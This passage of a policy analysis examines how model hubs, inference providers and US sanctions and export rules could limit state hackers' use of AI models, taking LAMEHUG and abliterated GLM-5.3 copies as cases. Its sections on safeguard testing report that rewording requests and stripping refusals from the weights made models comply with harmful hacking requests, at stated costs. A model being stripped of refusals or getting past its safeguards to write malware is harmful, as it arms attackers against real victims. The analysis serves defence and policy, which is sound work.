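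Stricter hosting rules would affect state groups much less, because they can rent or steal the hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had hacked, which would let the group use its victims' computing power and keep its prompts away from commercial providers. Stricter rules might push more groups to do the same, although they would first have to break into a system without being discovered.

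Some providers' rules already seem to prohibit much of this business. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans developing malware, developing tools for breaking into systems without permission, and bypassing models' built-in safety measures. CloudSigma may suspend offenders immediately. But a provider that does not look at prompts will usually need someone else to report violations.

### Sharing evidence and dividing the work

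Security companies share indicators, which are traces that help others recognise the same attack. These include the fingerprints of malicious files, server addresses and, for malware that uses AI, the text of its prompts. Simonovich published all three for LAMEHUG, so any provider could search incoming requests for the same prompts. Potential victims could use the findings as well. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends looking for a Python program that contacts Hugging Face, since this is unusual on most office networks.

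Sharing information about attackers takes little effort, but it has risks. A mistake by one company can lead several others to close the same person's accounts. Prompts may contain a victim's documents, so companies should share only the parts that the attackers wrote. Attackers can also learn from published indicators what to change, so it makes sense to send keys that still work privately to the company that can revoke them. National cyber agencies can combine reports from many victims, though they are unlikely to report operations by their own government or its allies.

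It is harder to establish who is responsible when a hub passes requests to another company. Hugging Face says in its notes on routing that outside providers are responsible for their own security. That covers protecting the provider's servers but leaves open who should look for abuse or respond to a report.

Hugging Face knows which account sent a request and can revoke that account's token. The outside provider runs the model and can filter prompts or take the model offline. If the provider cannot see which Hugging Face user is behind a request, it can block a prompt but cannot close the user's account. Its only other option might be to stop accepting requests from Hugging Face, which would cut off all the hub's users.

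The hub could sensibly handle accounts, tokens and complaints, while the provider screens content. They could give every request a shared reference number, so that the provider could report a prompt and the hub could find the account without giving the provider the user's name. They would also need staff who could respond quickly to each other. If users connect with their own provider key, the provider has both the account and the prompts, so it should do all of this itself.

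When Hugging Face switches automatically between providers, it also has to make sure that its system does not treat a deliberate block as a breakdown. Otherwise, the system could send the same malicious request to a provider that has not blocked it.

Contracts can set out some of these duties. Atlas Cloud forbids its clients from giving their own users direct access to its API, or from reselling its service without adding much to it. This puts the client between Atlas Cloud and the people using the model, where it is better placed to deal with abuse. A routing service is useful because it adds so little, so it needs a different agreement about each party's duties.

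### What would have stopped LAMEHUG?

Google identified LAMEHUG in June 2025, and CERT-UA's findings became public on 17 July. The table shows what each measure could have achieved.

| Measure | Would it have stopped LAMEHUG? | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Not if the attackers stole the tokens; otherwise it would have made 270 accounts harder to get | Before the attack | Until they found other access |
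| Rate limit | No | – | – |
| General content filter | Probably not | – | – |
| Search for the known prompts | Yes | Once analysts had shared the text | Until the attackers reworded them |
| Longer logs | No, but they could have helped to find victims | After the first report | – |
| Revoking every token in the samples | Yes | Possibly June, otherwise mid-July | Until a new version carried new tokens |
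| Refusing to run Qwen2.5-Coder | Yes, but at the expense of many programmers | Any time | Until the attackers chose another model |

Researchers disagree about how the attackers got access. Fishbein treats LAMEHUG as an example of attackers abusing free accounts, citing a Splunk analysis that reported no built-in credentials. The tokens that Simonovich found are good evidence that the malware did carry credentials, but they do not show whether the attackers stole the tokens, as Google suspects, or opened the accounts themselves. An identity check would have helped only if the attackers had opened the accounts.

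Rate limits would have made no difference because the malware sent so few requests. One version used only two prompts per infected computer. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, 270 access tokens could have served 135,000 infected computers daily.

The fixed wording of the prompts was a better clue. Hugging Face could have stored only a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from its text, and checked whether many unrelated accounts were producing the same hash. Popular apps and programming tutorials would also produce matches, so someone would have had to review them. The attackers could have evaded the check by varying a few words, but it might have caught this first, rather careless version before anyone reported it.

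Revoking the tokens would have been the simplest and most reliable response. Google's report does not mention whether the company alerted Hugging Face in June. If it did, and Hugging Face revoked all the tokens at once so that the malware had no spares, the samples Google had would have stopped working several weeks before the Ukrainian alert.

Revoking the tokens could not have helped people who had already opened the attachment, because LAMEHUG copied their documents soon after it started. It would have protected people who opened the attachment later, until APT28 sent out a version with new tokens. APT28 could also have quickly switched to built-in commands. Revocation would therefore probably have delayed the group by days or perhaps weeks and caused it some extra work.

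Identifying the victims might have been more useful. If Hugging Face had kept the network addresses of requests made with those 270 tokens, it could have given them to CERT-UA, which could have warned each affected ministry. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, a search that began on 17 July would have reached back only to 17 June and could have missed the earliest victims.

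## What do access gates and removals achieve for downloadable models?

If APT28 had downloaded Qwen instead of querying it through Hugging Face, the platform would have had no access tokens to revoke and could only have gated or removed the file. Gates and removals probably deter some people with little skill or patience. They hinder a state agency very little, because it has to obtain a model only once and has the resources to remove the model's refusals itself.

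### From a ticked box to an invitation

The table lists the kinds of gate an uploader can choose, from the weakest to the strongest. Its last column is an estimate.

| Gate | What the visitor does | Who lets them in | Whom it probably stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | Logs in, accepts conditions, shares a username and email address | The site, automatically | Automated downloads without an account; people unwilling to leave an address |
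| Manual approval | Also answers questions and waits | The uploader | Applicants with no plausible story |
| Verified identity | Also proves who they are | The uploader, or a firm it hires to check documents | Most people who need to stay anonymous, but not an agency with a front company |
| Invitation only | Waits for the maker to choose them | The maker | Nearly everyone, until the maker publishes the weights or somebody leaks them |

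An uploader who asked applicants for passports would have to collect them, check them and keep them safe. A large company could do that, but a hobbyist with one popular model probably couldn't, and applicants would have little reason to trust a stranger with their documents.

A gate also covers only one repository, so it doesn't restrict copies that other people upload without one. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, third parties' copies may not require the login that the original maker requires. People can then download the model without leaving a record under their own account.

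A single leak is enough to defeat an approval gate, however well staff judge the other applicants. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, for anyone to download over a peer-to-peer network.

The maker can also use a gate to delay a release. In August 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai) announced its model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August.

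A two-week delay like this gives defenders a head start, but a short one, since organisations often take longer than that to install a patch. Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in that time. Within days of the release, other people had removed whatever refusals Z.ai added and put modified copies of GLM-5.3 online, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

Z.ai's licence also sets a condition for companies that sell hosted access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This could affect the biggest cloud companies, but it does not cover small hosts, including startups that sell access to models without refusals, or an agency that runs the model for itself.

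### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face made one of its first hard decisions about a model in 2022, before it had a policy to apply. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, had trained an open-source language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He called it GPT-4chan, let it post on the board more than 30,000 times, and then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), after three days Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in the model's discussion thread that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Switching these off would have kept out people who could not run a model themselves while still letting researchers study it. Staff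 eventually blocked access completely.

Kilcher had already run and stopped his bot by then, so blocking the model could only make it harder for others to run one like it. Delangue gave his reasons in public, so people could at least follow the argument.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face now has a content policy forbidding models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can therefore remove a model because of what its maker built it to do, even if nobody has used it yet, whereas GitHub generally waits until content directly supports an attack. Hugging Face's policy makes it easier to act early, but staff have to decide what the maker intended.

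Removing a model's refusals is weak evidence of malicious intent, because somebody who wants a model to discuss drugs, sex or politics freely may well remove all its refusals at once, including those about hacking. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That somewhat understates the risk, since some of the answers are working malware.

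In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as altered for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had another copy on the site, also without most of the model's refusals. The uploader said this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it, but this gate does little good because the uploader controls it, has been advertising the lack of restrictions, and has no obvious reason to turn anyone away.

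Other uploaders kept models online that they marketed for attacks. The creators of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and that they had tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. That model appears to violate the ban on models designed to generate malicious code. The policy, at least as Stokel-Walker describes it, has no exception for professional testers.

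Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may act mainly on complaints and have received fewer about the others. Or it may have objected to the advertisement's wording, which an uploader can easily change.

### How many models there are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories from the year before, but its search used a much longer list of words, including "roleplay" and "unlock". It would have picked up models that the July count left out, so the difference doesn't mean the number fell. Both counts miss any modified model with a neutral name.

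The 2025 study also tested 20 of the modified models on requests for material such as election disinformation and instructions for committing crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) complied as often as models five times as large.

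A model that does not refuse harmful requests may still be bad at hacking, and most of these 6,500 models are probably of little use to an intelligence service. The most important are derivatives of the few models that can find flaws and build exploits by themselves, and a hub could examine those derivatives individually. More than half of the repositories in the 2025 study used a file format intended for consumer computers, so much of the demand presumably comes from hobbyists.

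### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, the hub for image models. They argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or pictures because a model is both content and a tool. It may have memorised illegal or copyrighted material from its training data, so a hub can face complaints about the file's contents. People can also use the model in ways its maker never planned.

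A moderator can tell whether a picture breaks the rules by looking at it, but a model's harm depends on what someone later asks it to produce. One model can also produce an unlimited number of pictures or messages. On Civitai, users have made sexual images of real people without their consent, with tools that other users offered on the site. Some of those tools would also have had innocent uses. Gorwa and Veale add that someone planning harm can start from an ordinary general-purpose model, so a hub that removed every model built for abuse would still host plenty that could be used for it.

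State use is even harder to moderate. A visitor who tried GPT-4chan a few times could see that it produced offensive text. A general model that summarises stolen documents for an intelligence agency gives the same sort of answers as one that summarises contracts for a law firm, so neither the file nor its output would give a moderator a reason to remove it.

### What GLM-5.3 can do for an attacker

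Removing a model achieves more if the model is dangerous and hard to replace. The best-studied example is GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested for Anthropic a month after the weights came out (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The House committees relied on this study in their November report.

In the first test Vonk describes, the model had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second test, which involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released ten weeks before GLM-5.3, succeeded on none.

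An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one attempt to work, so the overall chance of success can be higher than the 12% rate for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since some flaws are harder than others and ten attempts at a hard one may all fail.

Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 outside the benchmarks. One of them let it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

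They then tested the safeguards in a simulated environment, trying several ways around them 50 times each. Rewording the request alone worked 64% of the time. After the researchers removed the refusals from the weights, the model complied all 50 times, so its true compliance rate in that environment is probably above 94%. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the altered model refused 2% to 12%, down from more than 90%. It did no worse on science questions than before. The same methods did not work on Claude with its safeguards in place.

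Removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours on a single chip and cost roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. So the copy that Hugging Face removed in October would have saved a downloader a few thousand dollars at most, plus some skilled work. That might matter to a student or a petty criminal, but it would make little difference to an intelligence agency.

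Some models need little alteration before they will help with hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the ordinary version of GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Taking down abliterated copies of such a model would achieve very little while the original stayed up.

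As Vonk notes, Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits when open weights look dangerous. Vonk adds that Anthropic wrote of a release "without meaningful safeguards" but did not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. But others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. Irregular, a security research firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

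### How far open weights are behind

Recent estimates all put open-weight models months behind closed ones, rather than the years that would seriously disadvantage a state that had to rely on them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Vonk reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for the same model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

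These estimates use different tests and scoring methods, so I wouldn't read much into the differences between them. On ExploitBench, for example, GLM-5.3 scored 12% in Anthropic's tests and 61.1% in CAISI's. Anthropic counted the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success. The best American model scored 100% in CAISI's tests, which suggests a wider gap than the one Anthropic found between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

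The lag shows what an agency gives up by using open weights instead of the best closed model. If a hub removes a model, the agency loses only the difference between that model and the next best one it can still download. This loss is smaller and may not last long. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from a different Chinese company, was better, and GLM-5.3 then overtook both. Removing GLM-5.2 in June would have held an agency back for a few months at most, unless the hub had also removed the later models.

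A delay of a few months can still matter in a particular operation. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with last year's model might not have produced those exploits in time. But removal would help only if the attacker had not already downloaded the model.

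### The hardware needed

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, according to Cornelißen. Z.ai distributes it at two bytes per parameter, which makes a file of about 1,500 GB. Compression can reduce this to about half a byte:

753 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 377 billion bytes, or 377 GB

An accelerator is a chip made for running and training AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB. The compressed model would fit in one server, with about 260 GB left for the text it is processing. In practice, people usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Cornelißen lists compressed files of this kind at 365 to 467 GB, which would still fit. Compression also makes a model somewhat less accurate, so the smaller version may be worse at hacking than the one Anthropic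 tested.

Anthropic's figures imply that one accelerator rents for about $2 an hour, so eight would cost $16 an hour, or roughly $11,500 for a month of continuous use. Any intelligence agency could afford that, and so could many criminal groups, though the criminal groups would have to find a company willing to rent to them or rent under somebody else's name.

Cornelißen calculates that a cheaper machine, an Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000, could just about load the 467 GB version, though the model would run much more slowly than on a server. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters and needs about 160 GB at half a byte per parameter. Anthropic's researchers used Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices.

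Cornelißen doubts that the release helped attackers as much as headlines suggested, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid for ordinary hosted access. That is true of the cost, but an agency might well pay $11,500 a month to avoid being watched and cut off. CopyCop probably moved to its own servers for the same reason.

One server can handle only so many requests at a time, so an agency that wanted hundreds of AI agents attacking different targets would need many more servers. A shortage of accelerators could slow a large campaign, but it would not keep a small team from using the model.

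### Where people go after a removal

Somebody who cannot find a model on Hugging Face can usually get a copy elsewhere. Z.ai's licence lets anyone pass on GLM-5.3, so most copies are legal. In June 2026, Tom Uren wrote in Lawfare that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. His view seems right when the bad actors are intelligence agencies.

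It may be less true of people with fewer resources. Direct evidence is limited, but people seem to prefer whatever is easiest to find. In the 2025 study, the busiest 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads of modified models. The study also describes other hubs as far less widely used. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of the supply by acting against fairly few accounts, at least until other uploaders took their place.

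Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar argument to Stokel-Walker. He said determined criminals can remove a model's refusals themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone a model with the refusals already removed. Security researchers quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) worried that cheap open models were making it easier for malicious hackers to automate attacks. If making attacks cheaper and easier brings in new attackers, reversing that should discourage some of them.

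But casual users may give up before attackers do. A student curious about an abliterated model will probably lose interest if it takes an hour to find, while a ransomware gang that expects to earn money will keep looking. The gang can also try rewording its requests to the ordinary model, or buy hosted access from a company like Abliteration AI. A removal could therefore greatly reduce downloads but only slightly reduce attacks.

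Hugging Face could check its own records to see whether downloads of similar models rose after it removed the GLM-5.3 copy in October, and by how much. If they rose by about as much as the removed copy had been getting, the removal did little except move people to those models. The company would still not know what people did with the models, and it could not see downloads from other sites.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, which makes the site a limited alternative source of abliterated models. This might inconvenience a small foreign group that wanted a ready-made copy, but not one that could modify the original weights itself.

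### China and the states that depend on others' models

China would lose almost nothing if an American hub removed a model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington research group Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models. CAISI thought one of their models, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. The Chinese military therefore has less reason to use a foreign model now than when its researchers built ChatBIT. Removing GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face would mainly affect users outside China.

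Russia has companies that make language models, including Sber and Yandex, but the best-known Russian operations used foreign ones. APT28 and CopyCop probably picked their models because they were good enough and easy to get. If Hugging Face had removed those models, the groups could have continued after spending some time finding another source or adapting their tools to another model.

Iran and North Korea are not known to have produced a leading model. Hackers from both countries used Gemini in the cases that Google published, which suggests that they depend on foreign companies' models. In principle, they have more to lose from restrictions than China does. But each country needs only one copy of the weights, and an operator abroad can download it under a false name.

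Hardware is a bigger problem for Iran and North Korea, since the United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to them. But a single server is fairly easy to smuggle, or to rent through a front company, and it doesn't have to use American chips. Cornelißen notes that Z.ai lists Huawei's Ascend chips among the hardware that can run GLM-5.3. The restrictions are more likely to limit how many copies of the model the two countries can run at once than to stop them from running it.

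Russia, Iran and North Korea depend more on Chinese model makers than on American hubs. If Z.ai and its competitors stopped publishing weights, groups from these countries could keep using the copies they had, but those would soon be out of date. GLM-5.2 could complete none of the tasks in Anthropic's second test, but ten weeks later its successor could complete some of them. Z.ai has already held a model back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. A longer delay would keep a model off every hub, whereas Hugging Face can remove one only from its own site.

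## What do sanctions and export controls require of a hub?

US law forbids a hub to run models for certain foreign agencies, but it probably lets those agencies download a public file. This result comes from two sets of rules, both of which Hugging Face must obey as a US company. Sanctions cover almost any dealing with particular parties, while export controls depend mainly on what leaves the country, where it goes and what the recipient will do with it.

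### Whom a hub may not serve

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main US sanctions list. An American company needs a licence to give anyone on the list money, goods or services, even free ones. OFAC listed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in December 2016. The entry covers all its units, including Unit 26165, which investigators associate with APT28. Iran's Revolutionary Guards are on the list under several programmes. In September 2019 OFAC added North Korea's Lazarus Group and two related groups. One of those two, Andariel, is roughly the group Google calls APT45, which Google saw sending thousands of prompts to Gemini.

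The People's Liberation Army as a whole is not on the sanctions list, so export controls matter more for China. The ban does cover unlisted companies if listed persons own at least half of them.

In December 2024, OFAC sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which Recorded Future connects with CopyCop, for propaganda made with AI. The listing bars American companies from serving the centre. But according to the Treasury, the centre had already built a server, partly paid for by the GRU, to run its AI tools without relying on foreign hosting companies that would block it.

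OFAC can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake, though only a wilful violation is a crime. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. OFAC asks for far less from companies that reported themselves and had a sensible system for checking customers. In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, when the maximum penalty was over $400 million. Most of the apparent violations involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea.

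The German software company SAP distributed software by download, which is closer to what a hub does. In 2021 it agreed to pay three US agencies more than $8 million, partly because users in Iran had downloaded its software and updates thousands of times. SAP's own auditors had warned for years that it was not checking where the downloads went. But SAP's software was commercial and went to customers, while most of a hub's files are public.

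European law treats honest mistakes more leniently. In 2020 the EU listed Unit 26165, under its other name, the 85th Main Centre for Special Services, for hacking the German parliament. Companies in the EU may not make "economic resources" available to the unit, but they are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so. This would help Hugging Face's French business, or a French provider such as Scaleway, if an operator had deceived it.

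### The exemption for informational materials

Congress has limited OFAC's power over information. Since 1988, the Berman Amendment has stopped the president from using the main sanctions statute to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress extended this protection in 1994 to any format or medium. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the amendment with the exception for published software in the export rules, and describes both as reflecting First Amendment free-speech values.

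OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. The material has to be complete before the transaction, so an American publisher can sell an existing book to a buyer in Tehran but cannot rely on the exemption to write one to order. OFAC's rules for Iran also exclude software that is subject to export controls.

A public weights file meets these conditions fairly well. It is complete before anyone asks for it, and export controls mostly do not apply to published files. It is less certain that weights count as "informational". In 2020 two federal courts blocked parts of the government's attempt to ban TikTok, partly because of the Berman Amendment. But a court might see a model as closer to a machine than to a film, because people run weights rather than watch them.

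A hosted model's answer does not exist until somebody sends the prompt, so it resembles a book written to order. Harvard Law Review considers Anthropic's Fable and its outputs "arguably informational materials", and notes that one company has argued this in a lawsuit. Even if that is right about an answer on Roman history, OFAC seems unlikely to accept it for commands sent to malware. The exemption therefore protects downloads much better than it protects inference.

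### GitHub's restrictions in Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub has had to apply sanctions law to ordinary programmers. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users there lost their private repositories and paid services but could still use public repositories. GitHub's chief executive at the time, Nat Friedman, said that the company had no choice and that, as it understood the law, it could not warn anyone in advance. GitHub based the restrictions on where people lived rather than on their nationality. It determined location partly from network addresses, and offered an appeal form for people it had placed in the wrong country.

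In January 2021 GitHub announced that OFAC had licensed it to offer all its services, free and paid, in Iran. It had spent two years persuading the government that developers' use of the site served the US policy of promoting free speech and the free flow of information. The licence covered ordinary developers, but GitHub still had to refuse anyone on US sanctions lists. Syrians did not get this access until September 2025, after the United States had ended most of its sanctions on their country.

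The Iran licence is a good precedent for a model hub that wants to serve students and researchers in a sanctioned country, but a small company may not be able to spend two years on an application. A general licence, which the Treasury widened in 2022, needs no application and covers many internet communication services for Iranians outside the government. A chat website might qualify under it, but it is less clear whether a coding model that returns Windows commands would.

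Sanctions also affect the people who upload. In April 2022 BleepingComputer reported that GitHub had suspended accounts linked to two Russian banks that the United States had just blocked, including one belonging to Sberbank's AI laboratory. Some individual developers lost their accounts too. In late 2024, however, Sberbank released the weights of one of its GigaChat models on Hugging Face. Hosting them is not obviously unlawful, since the exemption covers information entering the United States as well as leaving it. Selling Sberbank private storage or computing time would be much harder to justify.

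Blocking whole countries would not help Hugging Face much against the GRU. The United States has no general embargo on Russia, so ordinary Russians may use the site, and a hub that blocked only embargoed countries would let in every Russian network address. In the best-known block on Hugging Face, Chinese users lost normal access in 2023, apparently because their own government cut off the site. Chinese companies have continued to publish models there.

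### Tornado Cash

In August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list. Tornado Cash was software on the Ethereum blockchain that mixed users' cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. OFAC said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. GitHub then took down the project's repositories and suspended contributors' accounts.

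Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted a copy of the code on GitHub for teaching and research, with legal support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In September OFAC clarified that Americans could copy the open-source code, publish it and teach with it, as long as they made no forbidden transactions with Tornado Cash. GitHub restored the repositories in read-only form about a week later.

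In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning some of the Tornado Cash programs. These programs were immutable, so their developers could no longer change them or stop anybody from using them. The court reasoned that OFAC may block only property, and that nobody could own such a program. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

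Downloaded weights are similar to those programs, but a hub still controls its own repositories and endpoints, so the ruling does not help it much. OFAC's clarification helps more because it distinguishes publishing code from dealing with a listed party. By the same reasoning, a hub could probably keep an ordinary model online after learning that a listed agency had used it.

GitHub kept lawful code offline for six weeks because it did not know what the sanctions listing covered. Strict liability encourages such removals, since a host risks a fine for leaving material up and almost nothing for taking it down. If OFAC lists a model or its maker, it could prevent similar removals by publishing guidance on the same day.

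### Why published weights fall outside the export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main export controls. Its rules do not cover "published" software or technology, which includes anything posted on a public website without restrictions on sharing it further. A company can therefore post a powerful model's weights on Hugging Face and let people in Moscow or Beijing download them without an export licence.

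The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule controlled only the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

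Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open weights escaped that control because nobody can contain them once they are public. The government could still try to stop a maker from publishing. According to a recommendation in Just Security, this would force developers to check their customers, "destroying the core of open access", without doing much about foreign risks. Stopping publication this way would also do nothing about GLM or Qwen, whose makers publish from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints".

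A gate can affect whether a model counts as published. If anyone who ticks a box gets the file at once, the model is probably still published. Its status is less clear if the uploader chooses whom to approve, or if the model's licence forbids passing on the weights. An unpublished model is an ordinary item under the export rules, so the exporter can send it to most countries without an export licence but needs one for a few destinations and for certain users, including foreign military intelligence. An uploader who adds a selective gate for safety may therefore take on a legal duty they did not have before.

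An exporter's duties would probably fall on the uploader rather than the hub. In a 2009 opinion on renting out computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated the customer, not the service provider, as the exporter of whatever the customer sends abroad. The same reasoning seems to fit a hub that only stores files, but it fits less well if the hub's own staff decide who gets access.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

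In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American items without a licence. BIS said that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. The listing restricts what Americans send to Zhipu but not what they receive from it. Hugging Face can therefore host GLM, and its security team could lawfully use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in.

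Being on the Entity List does not stop an organisation from downloading published models from an American hub. The National University of Defence Technology, whose researchers shrank an image-processing model for drones, has been on the list since 2015, and the export rules still allow it to download any public model.

Routing requests to Zhipu is riskier. Suppose an American engineer pastes a company's unpublished source code into a request for a GLM model, and Hugging Face sends it to Zhipu's own service because that service is the fastest. Unpublished code is normally subject to export controls, so the engineer may have exported it to a company on the US Entity List without knowing where it went. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by sending requests to Zhipu only when the user has chosen it by name.

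Being on OFAC's list would be far more disruptive for Zhipu than being on the Entity List. A hub could no longer exchange payments with the company or sell it services, although the exemption might still let the hub host Zhipu's weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, according to Lawfare, and others want to make companies liable for hosting those models. Neither measure would apply to a Russian unit that uses a model from Meta.

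### Support for foreign military intelligence

Since 2021 a BIS export rule has required Americans to get a licence before they knowingly support military intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries, even if they export nothing. "Support" includes any service that they know may assist or benefit such an agency. When it introduced the rule, BIS gave the GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau as examples of such agencies.

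This is probably the most important export rule for hosted inference. If Hugging Face knew that a customer was a Chinese signals-intelligence unit, it would need a licence to run even a public Chinese model for that customer. OFAC's list does not include the People's Liberation Army, and this rule fills much of that gap.

A hub's obligations under the export rules depend on what it knows, however. BIS counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and a company cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring the evidence. BIS has given no figure for a high probability, so it is debatable whether CERT-UA's "moderate" confidence that APT28 was behind LAMEHUG would qualify. A cautious company would treat such a report as enough to cut off the accounts involved.

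BIS can also remove the doubt by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular activity needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. In June 2026 BIS used one to restrict access to a hosted AI model for the first time.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. Its ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everybody.

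*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

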